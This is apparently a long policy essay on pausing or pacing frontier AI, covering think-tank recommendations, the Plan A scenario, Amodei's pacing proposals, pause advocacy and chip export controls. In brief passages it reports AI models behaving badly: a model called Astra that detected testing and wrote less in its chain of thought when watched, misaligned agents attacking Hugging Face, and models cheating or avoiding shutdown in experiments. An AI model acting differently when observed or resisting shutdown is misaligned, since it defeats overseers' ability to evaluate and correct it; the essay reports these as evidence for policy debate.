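The letter doesn't specify the tools. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded with a list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They are also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

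They think the government should specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies cross one, the government should give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. This would pace the companies' work without halting it, but they think even this would be impossible without preparation now.

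Because they are unsure, they accept only measures that meet five criteria:

- The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
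- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third criterion keeps *C* low in the calculation above, and the last keeps *H* low. The 23 recommendations that pass fall into seven areas. Transparency and state capacity would help the government see what is happening and respond to it. A risk-management strategy would favour defensive and commercial uses of AI. Work on verification would make agreements possible between countries that distrust each other, and work on resilience would help society withstand disruption. In competition with China, a longer American lead would provide time and bargaining power, and diplomacy would keep international cooperation possible.

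Fist and colleagues first recommend that companies and industry bodies publish what they know about the automation of AI research, including how well AI performs particular research tasks and how far each company has automated its own work. They don't want the law to require this, but they think staff should press their managers to do it. They present such openness as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities.

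The recommendation may not meet their own fourth criterion, because a company that publishes helps its secretive rivals and gets nothing back. They answer that most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical measures, so publishing those would reveal little. They also argue that the public interest in a company's own progress in automation outweighs the commercial sensitivity of that information. That is a good reason for the public to want the information, but a company may still prefer to wait for others to publish first.

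Their second recommendation does call for legislation, in which Congress would protect whistleblowers and require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research, about incidents, and about the documents describing the values they train their models to follow. These rules would cover models used only internally, because a company can use a model for research long before selling it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would partly do this by requiring developers to publish how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

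The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, comes closer to what a conditional pause would need. It would require a report when an internal model shows, without being prompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate work on advanced AI. A government that planned to act at some threshold of automation would need this information. The report would also be useful to a government that didn't intend to pause, so the measure does well on the third criterion.

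An incremental campaigner would back both recommendations, but Fist and colleagues have their own reason for acting early. They fear that a backlash against AI will produce crude policies such as broad bans on new data centres, and they see preparation partly as protection against a badly designed pause.

### Plan A and the order of steps

*Plan A*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, puts the political decision near the beginning. It describes, year by year until 2040, what would happen if the United States made only good choices while other countries behaved as they naturally would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the scenario, and is a friendly account because the blog's author helped write it.

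The steps come in this order:

1. A run of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it can't control events while the race continues. The president proposes a joint regulatory regime to China, which accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
3. They find the existing chips. The forecasters estimate that they could locate 98.5% of them.
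4. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.
5. With each able to see what the other is computing, they choose a speed for AI development.

AI development can be too slow as well as too fast. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the blog points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and the forecasters calculate that these would take somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Meanwhile chips and algorithms keep improving, until somebody can train a dangerous system on a university laboratory's equipment and no inspector can find it. Plan A therefore gives the two governments a decade or two to finish the work they slowed down to do. Barnett's indefinite pause would fail by this standard too.

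The employees want tools before a decision, while in Plan A the decision produces most of the tools. The two approaches are still largely compatible, because work on monitoring is worth starting before anybody agrees to anything. According to the blog, the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If engineers begin only after the presidents have signed, each side must trust the other for that long, and the plan assumes that they can't. Joint control of chip factories does have to wait for an agreement, because it requires China's consent as well as preparation in Washington.

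Advocates can use Plan A as a list of what would still be missing if a wise American president took office. It doesn't show that the agreement is likely, because the president's wisdom is an assumption of the scenario.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei is the most powerful person to argue for something like the middle position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He says he has since changed his mind about speed because AI now helps to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents will do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra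 year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
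- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

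By 30 November, Amodei was asking for a statute, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for one. The table lists them beside what companies already do voluntarily, using details from two reports on the essay, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (in Italian).

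| Principle | What the law would require | Voluntary practice by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks before releasing models and before training or using them internally | Anthropic has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models | Major companies already use outside testers before release |
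| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work in the company with employee-like access | Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones | Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | The government can block training or use if capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up | Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks |

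Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The last principle amounts to a conditional pause, because it lets the government stop a company's training when the company reaches dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

Yet in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His views are consistent if he expects companies to pass the tests. If none could, his law would produce the general halt he opposes, and the likelihood of that depends heavily on where Congress sets the limits.

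In a review of the second essay, Mowshowitz objects that the point about authoritarian states applies only to a unilateral pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that bound everyone. Amodei's other two reasons still count against a global pause. His belief that AI can be built safely is the more important one, because the benefits depend on it. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he believes this, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

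Whether a global pause is feasible also depends on the tools for verifying it. The United States and China can't agree on a pause in 2026 partly because they lack those tools, and the employees' letter, which Amodei signed, asks governments to develop them. Politics may be the larger obstacle. Trump's refusal is one example, and Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. His second essay is unlikely to change minds in Beijing, since it also asks Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

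### Looking responsible while racing

Amodei has a large financial interest in how people receive these proposals. Anthropic listed its shares only weeks before the second essay, and they rose about 9% the day it came out, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. One day's trading doesn't show what investors were reacting to. But in the September essay, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a leading company has the most advantage to lose. Alberto notes that some readers saw that essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale.

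The same suspicion applies to the whole middle position, because a company can sign letters about future tools, let in some evaluators, get credit for it and continue as before. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate incidents, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the superintelligence ban, responded to the second essay by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

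Mowshowitz, who supports most of the five principles, gives more specific reasons for doubt. In practice, the evaluators get less access than employees do, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote to comply with California's AI transparency law and another that it treats as its real policy.

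The companies' defence is that none of them can slow down much alone without giving the lead to a less careful rival. The letter says this too, and it is the reason for wanting tools that bind everyone. That pressure could explain why Anthropic's wait is only 14 days, at most a quarter of what Amodei would put into law, but the company could also have chosen a wait too short to hurt it.

His positions on the law are better evidence of sincerity, because they would put burdens on Anthropic. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he says a careless company should be open to lawsuits even if it obeyed those rules. A company that only wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for one weak national rule and immunity for following it. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

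Campaigners can test the other companies in a similar way when the new Congress meets. OpenAI, for example, has endorsed the idea of building tools to pace AI, so campaigners could ask its lobbyists which capability limit and how many days of waiting the company would accept in a bill.

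## The case for asking for a pause directly

Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, would stop frontier development first and work out how to make it safe afterwards. This reverses the order in the employees' letter. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, she calls a pause the simplest policy, because people shouldn't make a problem worse while deciding how to solve it.

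The full argument for asking directly has five steps, and different advocates stress different ones:

1. Only a halt would prevent the catastrophe, because weaker rules leave companies free to build the systems that would cause it.
2. Time is short, so a programme of small laws would finish too late.
3. The public already wants strong rules.
4. Politicians can't adopt a policy that nobody asks them for.
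5. An advocate who asks for less than she believes necessary misinforms politicians about the danger.

### What the groups want, and what else they support

PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to proceed. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a 2024 interview, Elmore defined a pause as indefinite and global, ideally under a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She expected her group to spend its time protesting outside AI companies. By June 2026 it mostly helped voters talk to their elected representatives, and she had moved to Washington to be closer to that work, as she explains in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

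Her group also helps with smaller measures. Elmore says congressional offices have begun asking PauseAI US what AI legislation exists, and that the group has been compiling examples for them. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast and volunteers for the group, says congressional staff asked how much money the American testing centre should get. The volunteers said it should get more than the British one, which is much the same answer an incremental campaigner would have given.

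The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to impose a worldwide, indefinite halt on progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. It is the least receptive of these groups to weak bills. Its president, Nate Soares, thinks one of the best-known American safety bills did no good at best and considerable harm at worst. But he objects to what the bill implied about the danger, so he could presumably support a modest bill that described the danger accurately.

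ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, has a similar aim. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, opens with a 20-year ban on superintelligence. Yet the statement it asks British parliamentarians to sign mentions the risk of extinction and calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by the end of 2025. A politician can support that wording without supporting a halt, so the signatures show support for something weaker than ControlAI's own goal.

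So all of these groups would accept some measures short of a treaty. They differ from Levin and Watney mainly in what they ask for first and how they describe the danger.

### If only a halt is enough

Suppose companies are about to build systems smarter than people, and nobody knows how to control them. A law that makes a company publish its safety plan doesn't change what the company builds, and neither does a whistleblower law unless somebody acts on what the whistleblower reveals. On this view, a weak rule leaves nearly all of the danger in place even if every company obeys it.

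Mandatory tests and audits look more promising, but they depend on testers being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes the testing of OpenAI's model Astra. The model detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Researchers also check models by reading the chain of thought, a written log of the model's reasoning, but Astra wrote much less in it when told that somebody was reading. OpenAI released the model after the testers told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe.

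This is good evidence against voluntary testing and against laws that only require companies to run tests and publish the results. It is weaker evidence that nothing short of a halt would help. A law forbidding release whenever independent testers can't vouch for a model would have kept Astra off the market while letting other work continue. Pause advocates can reply that the danger may begin inside the company, before release, and that if testers can't vouch for any advanced model, such a law would in effect be a halt.

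Elmore also objects to plans that let development continue up to some danger point, comparing the surgical pause to braking right before a cliff. She argues that anyone who knew exactly where the cliff was would already have solved much of the problem, and that governments need to hear a request long before they can act on it. Her argument works well against a pause that tries to start at the perfect moment, but less well against a conditional pause with a cautious trigger, which could start at the first warning sign even if no one knew exactly where the danger point was.

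MIRI's staff add that a ban would be easier for governments than careful management. Bensinger made this point in 2024 against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected the American government to take over the development of superintelligence and use its lead to make it safe. Under that plan, officials would have to solve a long series of new scientific problems within months without a serious mistake, whereas governments often ban things, frequently by copying each other's laws.

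One reader accepted that coordination would be safer but wanted to know who would run the international body, who would pay for it and what would happen if the United States and China disagreed. Those questions matter because a ban is harder to enforce than to state. So a pause campaign needs somebody to build enabling measures, even if the campaigners never work on them. Bensinger thought that with luck and good laws a pause might gain several decades for work on alignment and other approaches, but he didn't consider it a permanent solution.

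### Months rather than years

Levin conceded in 2024 that his strategy makes little sense if only about three years remain. Some researchers now think less time remains. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He relies heavily on METR's November assessment of how far Anthropic has automated its own research. He thinks that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months.

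Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to head safety at the US AI Safety Institute, is nearly as worried. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work can handle further advances.

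Christiano also gives a reason to stop before anyone builds a very powerful system. If a company builds one and holds it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will steal it, or the techniques for building it, because the companies' security is too weak.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and they come from people who were already worried about AI. Still, politicians have started repeating them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Ansari thinks action "can't wait until 2027". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

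A short deadline is a problem for treaties as well as for small laws that take years to produce results. Jurkovic says most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things unlikely to help in time, but his alternatives don't include a campaign for a treaty. He recommends pressing the AI companies to slow down without government involvement, and lobbying California for a law or executive order. He would lobby in Washington for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

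Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty between the United States and China won't happen if things continue as they are. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after an AI incident that kills people, and they want the means to enforce a deal to be ready by then. They share most of PauseAI's fears but disagree with it about the politics.

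One company could stop much faster than two governments could agree to. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. The company writes its own definition of a pause to fit how its teams already work, then invites other companies and countries to improve it. It moves its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses.

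Companies often say they would stop if the others did, but Geoffrey Irving doubts that this promise is easier to obtain than his version, in which a company stops first and sees what happens. A company that made the conditional promise would later have to decide, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Stopping first has a limited downside, though a company with a narrow lead could still lose it.

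Irving was answering Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supports a global pause. Alexander had criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), under which companies and countries would stop regardless of what their rivals do, and employees would resign. Mowshowitz summarises the objection before disputing it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance lies in AI companies that take alignment seriously. In his view, persuading their most careful people to leave would reduce that chance.

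Alexander's objection applies more to urging people to resign from Anthropic than to requesting a treaty. A campaigner can ask Congress to negotiate a halt without telling anybody to leave the company. Elmore does both because she thinks nobody serious about safety can work there. She therefore has to accept Alexander's trade-off or deny that the people working there are doing much good.

### What voters want and what politicians hear

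Elmore started campaigning in April 2023, when polls taken after the open letter had shown strong support for regulating AI. Until then, she says, people in AI safety had assumed that the public couldn't understand the issue and that raising it with politicians would make them lose credibility. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans, from across the political spectrum, now think AI is moving too fast.

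Somebody could answer "too fast" without supporting a treaty, because they are worried about jobs, for example, or would be content with Amodei's waiting periods. The figure also doesn't show how many people would choose a candidate because of AI. But if the Mackinac Center is right that politicians look mainly at what they can support without risking re-election, the argument requires only that enough voters wouldn't punish a politician who proposes a halt, even if they don't demand one. The poll does support that.

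Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, wants to tell the general public what they could lose if AI development goes unchecked. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that some of her colleagues think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" whose awakening could have almost any result. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous.

The claim that politicians can't adopt what nobody asks for is about preparation as well as persuasion. Elmore says other safety organisations have told her privately to wait for a warning shot, after which public support would come with almost no effort. She replies that movements that look spontaneous usually have organisers and a network already in place, and that there may be no warning before the catastrophe.

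Her best example is from September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the danger. About four days later, PauseAI US took volunteers to meet their representatives, and Elmore describes a "wild" change in how the offices received them. Shapira remembers staff ruling out a treaty only weeks earlier.

This is a campaigner's account of her own success, and it doesn't show how much was due to three years of campaigning and how much to one resignation. Elmore compares the change to water that absorbs heat for a long time before it suddenly boils. The offices had become more interested in AI danger, but the request that Shapira reports receiving afterwards was about a testing centre's budget, not a halt.

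By late 2026, some legislators are also asking for a halt. Sanders and Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, and in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel unveiled a British one. His bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. In 2023, a campaigner could help by being the first to mention a halt to a politician. Now that legislators have drafted bans, campaigners can help more by finding votes for them and helping to fix their weaknesses.

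### Soares on saying what one believes

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that more people, including those who work in policy, should say what they really think about AI danger, loudly and often. He writes that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if an advocate seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take the threat seriously if she presents it as serious and fairly obvious.

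Soares suspects that many advocates know they would feel uncomfortable saying something far from the accepted view, and wrongly conclude that their listeners would react badly. He had been meeting congressional staff since the summer of 2023 and found them more receptive than his colleagues expected. The informal survey of policymakers offers him some support, since nobody in it complained about radical ideas.

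He worries particularly about advocates who privately fear superintelligence but talk to Congress only about AI-assisted bioweapons. At best they waste the meeting, and at worst they distract a member of Congress from the main problem just as the member is starting to think about it. They also use up credibility, since it is hard to come back a year later and say that everyone is going to die, and people tend to notice when a visitor is holding something back.

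The sharpest disagreement was about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had wanted its supporters to say openly that it addressed a threat of extinction and to write the bill accordingly. He thinks the bill as written gave the impression that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem and that nobody could mention extinction and still be taken seriously. He also blames it for some of the political hostility that followed.

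A reader answered that a more restrictive bill would have been less likely to pass. Opponents could have attacked it more easily, and fewer people would have agreed that it was a step in the right direction. The reader couldn't see which opponents would have supported a stronger bill, and ruled out the AI companies and investors lobbying for a veto. The reader thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, but not by enough. They also thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

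Soares accepted part of this. He remembered saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he admitted hindsight might have affected his memory. He gave as much credit for the change in Washington to experiments in which models cheated or avoided being shut down, and to the people who bluntly explained them to members of Congress.

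The reader is probably right on the narrow question, since making a bill stricter rarely wins over the people lobbying against it. But the bill failed despite its moderation, and Soares was judging it by its effect on later debates. Nobody can know whether he was right about that effect, because it depends on how those debates would have gone if the 2024 bill had been different.

Advocates can also be candid without making a large request. An advocate can support an audit bill while telling a senator that she fears extinction, would like a treaty and thinks the bill would remove only a small part of the danger. Soares argues that people shouldn't hide their views, but it doesn't follow from this alone that they should spend their time on a pause. Another reader cautioned that although confidence helps, it is usually a mistake to act as though a belief is obvious when the listener doesn't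 find it so.

### The risk of stopping too much

Grace thinks her colleagues worry too much about excessive regulation. She considers it "way, way, way more important" to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She argues that even a badly written rule will very often do nothing worse than slow AI down unintentionally. Her argument supports tolerating clumsy rules, including small ones. It is less convincing for rules that send research to less careful developers. Belrose predicted in 2023 that a pause would do this.

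She also claims that people who stopped AI would probably start again. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She doesn't expect people to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

Later the same month, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argued almost the opposite. It attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. A pause, it argues, would break the momentum and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of scarce funding, and superintelligence might then never arrive. wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

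The investment argument plausibly explains how a pause could cause a long delay, but it gives less reason to think the delay would be permanent, because chips would keep improving and restarting would get cheaper every year. It also fits badly with the worry about compute overhang, which predicts that AI would advance suddenly after a pause rather than stall, so an opponent of a pause should choose between the two objections. Grace's view has a problem too, because if people are sure to want the technology back, they may restart it before anyone has made it safe.

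The disagreement depends heavily on how large the danger is. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if companies carry on, *r′* the chance if they resume after a halt, and *s* the chance that they never resume. Suppose, generously to wolajacy, that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, and leave aside the cost of waiting. Halting is then better if

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *r′*) > 1 − *r*

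If *r* is Christiano's 50% and a halt would lower it to 20%, halting is better as long as the chance of never resuming is below 37.5%. If a halt only lowered the risk from 10% to 5%, that chance would have to be below about 5%. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% for an indefinite pause would therefore be a much stronger objection for someone who thinks the danger is small than for Christiano. Barnett's figure also covers any delay of more than ten years, so the chance of never resuming should be lower.

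### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on the claim that only a halt suffices. If that claim is false, the other four steps support a different campaign, in which honest advocates with public opinion behind them demand good moderate rules quickly. Polls and candour can help a pause campaign succeed, but they aren't evidence that a pause is the right goal.

The case for asking for a pause can rest on a weaker claim than MIRI's. Christiano thinks there is an even chance of avoiding disaster without slowing down, and he still wants a pause. An advocate in his position can accept that weaker rules help, but believe a pause would remove so much more of the danger that even a small chance of getting one is worth pursuing. Dickens likewise compares how much each policy would reduce the danger and how likely it is to be adopted.

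Short timelines undermine the best argument for incremental policy, which is that small laws can lead to a halt. Someone who agrees that only a halt suffices could still start with small laws if there were ten years to build on them. With two years left, both that route and a treaty look too slow.

If someone thinks that strict tests, audits and a power to suspend dangerous models would remove most of the risk, they have no reason to accept the argument, even if time is short and polls favour a pause. To persuade them, a pause campaigner has to show why those rules would fail, and Astra's behaviour under test is a better starting point for that than a poll.

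## What compute controls would contribute to a pause

If the United States and China agreed to forbid training runs above a certain size, each government would need to know where the other country's large chip clusters are, who operates them and what they are computing. It would also need a way to stop a forbidden run or punish whoever started it. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't meet the others. For example, a satellite photograph can show a huge data centre without showing whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one.

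*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is MIRI's draft of such a treaty. A coalition of countries would cap training compute, locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Chips suit this purpose because they are expensive and specialised, only a few companies make them, and frontier training takes thousands of them. The coalition could enforce the rules with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt the development of superintelligence directly if it had to.

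Inspectors could instead look for data centres, since the largest use as much electricity as a power plant produces. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance, recommends tracking the chips, on the grounds that governments probably would not detect secret data centres. Developers may also be able to spread a training run over several smaller sites. Tracking chips is also difficult, partly because it is hard to define an AI chip.

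### Plan A's rules for chips

Plan A, the scenario in which Washington and Beijing jointly control the speed of AI development, contains an unusually complete set of chip rules. Scott Alexander lists them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Buyers do the same, and need further permission to resell.
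- Data centres that house the chips also register and admit inspectors, who check that they are very secure against cyberattack.
- Data centres that train AI enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and can prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the American or the Chinese government halt them at any time.

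For example, inspectors would count each chip made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, as it left the factory. TSMC could ship chips only to licensed buyers, who would have to install them in licensed data centres, where inspectors would count them again. If the factories had shipped a million chips and the data centres held 990,000, both governments would know that 10,000 were missing and which buyers to question.

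Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Most are in giant data centres, and Astral Codex Ten explains that the forecasters arrive at their estimate of 98.5% by assuming the rest would be traced through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They give a project using the hidden remainder less than a 10% chance of victory, so they think China would have no good reason to try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain even if the hidden project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. The agreement would slow China's declared projects too, but a country that is behind may still accept that trade-off.

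Several critics called these controls an Orwellian surveillance regime. Alexander answers that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection, and pharmacies must also show that their stock is secure and record sales in a database open to every doctor in the state. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander, who is a doctor, admits that the rules are maddening for doctors and patients and occasionally cause crippling shortages, but says that most people who don't make Xanax are unaffected. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the AI chip industry, now about as annoying to work in as the average industry, more annoying than about 95% of industries.

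Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because ordinary chips are poor substitutes for AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Ordinary chips have too little memory and communicate too slowly. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of these devices were on course to roughly double, the plan would cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

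Alexander concedes one real loss of freedom. After 2030, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But he suspects few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion to train, even without the ban.

The comparison with medicines works for registration and inspection but is weaker for the parts of Plan A that depend on agreement between rivals. No foreign government inspects American pharmacies or can shut them down. Drug regulators can also tolerate some theft, since a stolen box of Xanax harms few people, whereas a pause might fail if one government hid enough chips for one dangerous project. Chip inspectors would therefore have to find nearly all the chips, and may need powers that drug inspectors lack, such as the right to search unregistered buildings in other countries.

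### What export controls supply

The United States already regulates where advanced chips go. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship them to restricted countries, and the government can change what it licenses. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the resulting regulation allowed chips 13 times more powerful than before, but limited sales of each product in China to half the number shipped to American customers. It called the policy incoherent because applying it faithfully would block most sales, while applying it loosely would address none of the concerns behind export controls. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese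 buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Officials can learn from a licence who is supposed to receive a chip, but little about who will use it, because the buyer can rent it out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, without expressly covering rented computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies.

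BIS closed this route in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips installed earlier if an operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Exporters have to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers.

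This is a more useful precedent for a pause than an ordinary export ban, because it requires foreign data centres to learn who is using their chips and to ask for permission when the use changes. It may be vulnerable to legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for a law to give it this authority. Congress hasn't passed that law. BIS now maintains that the restriction has applied since 2023.

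The same rule formally repealed Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which came closer to a register. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to most countries and let data centre companies exceed the caps only if they met strict security standards and reported extensively on their activities. The government never enforced it. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, so some registration may come from the countries that house the chips.

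### The three chip bills

Supporters of tighter controls spent 2026 trying to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

**The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would allow several methods. Auditors can visit the buyer's site and count the chips. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips can certify that all of them are accounted for. A trusted server at a known location can also send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, but not which building it is in. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret identification key could fake its location. According to AGORA's summary, *Chip Security Act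 2025* (2025), exporters would also have to report tampering or diversion.

**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would restrict the chips themselves. The revised text that Lau and colleagues described on 1 December would permanently bar sales of the most advanced chips to China. Days later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* described a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months. Both accounts also mention limits on remote access.

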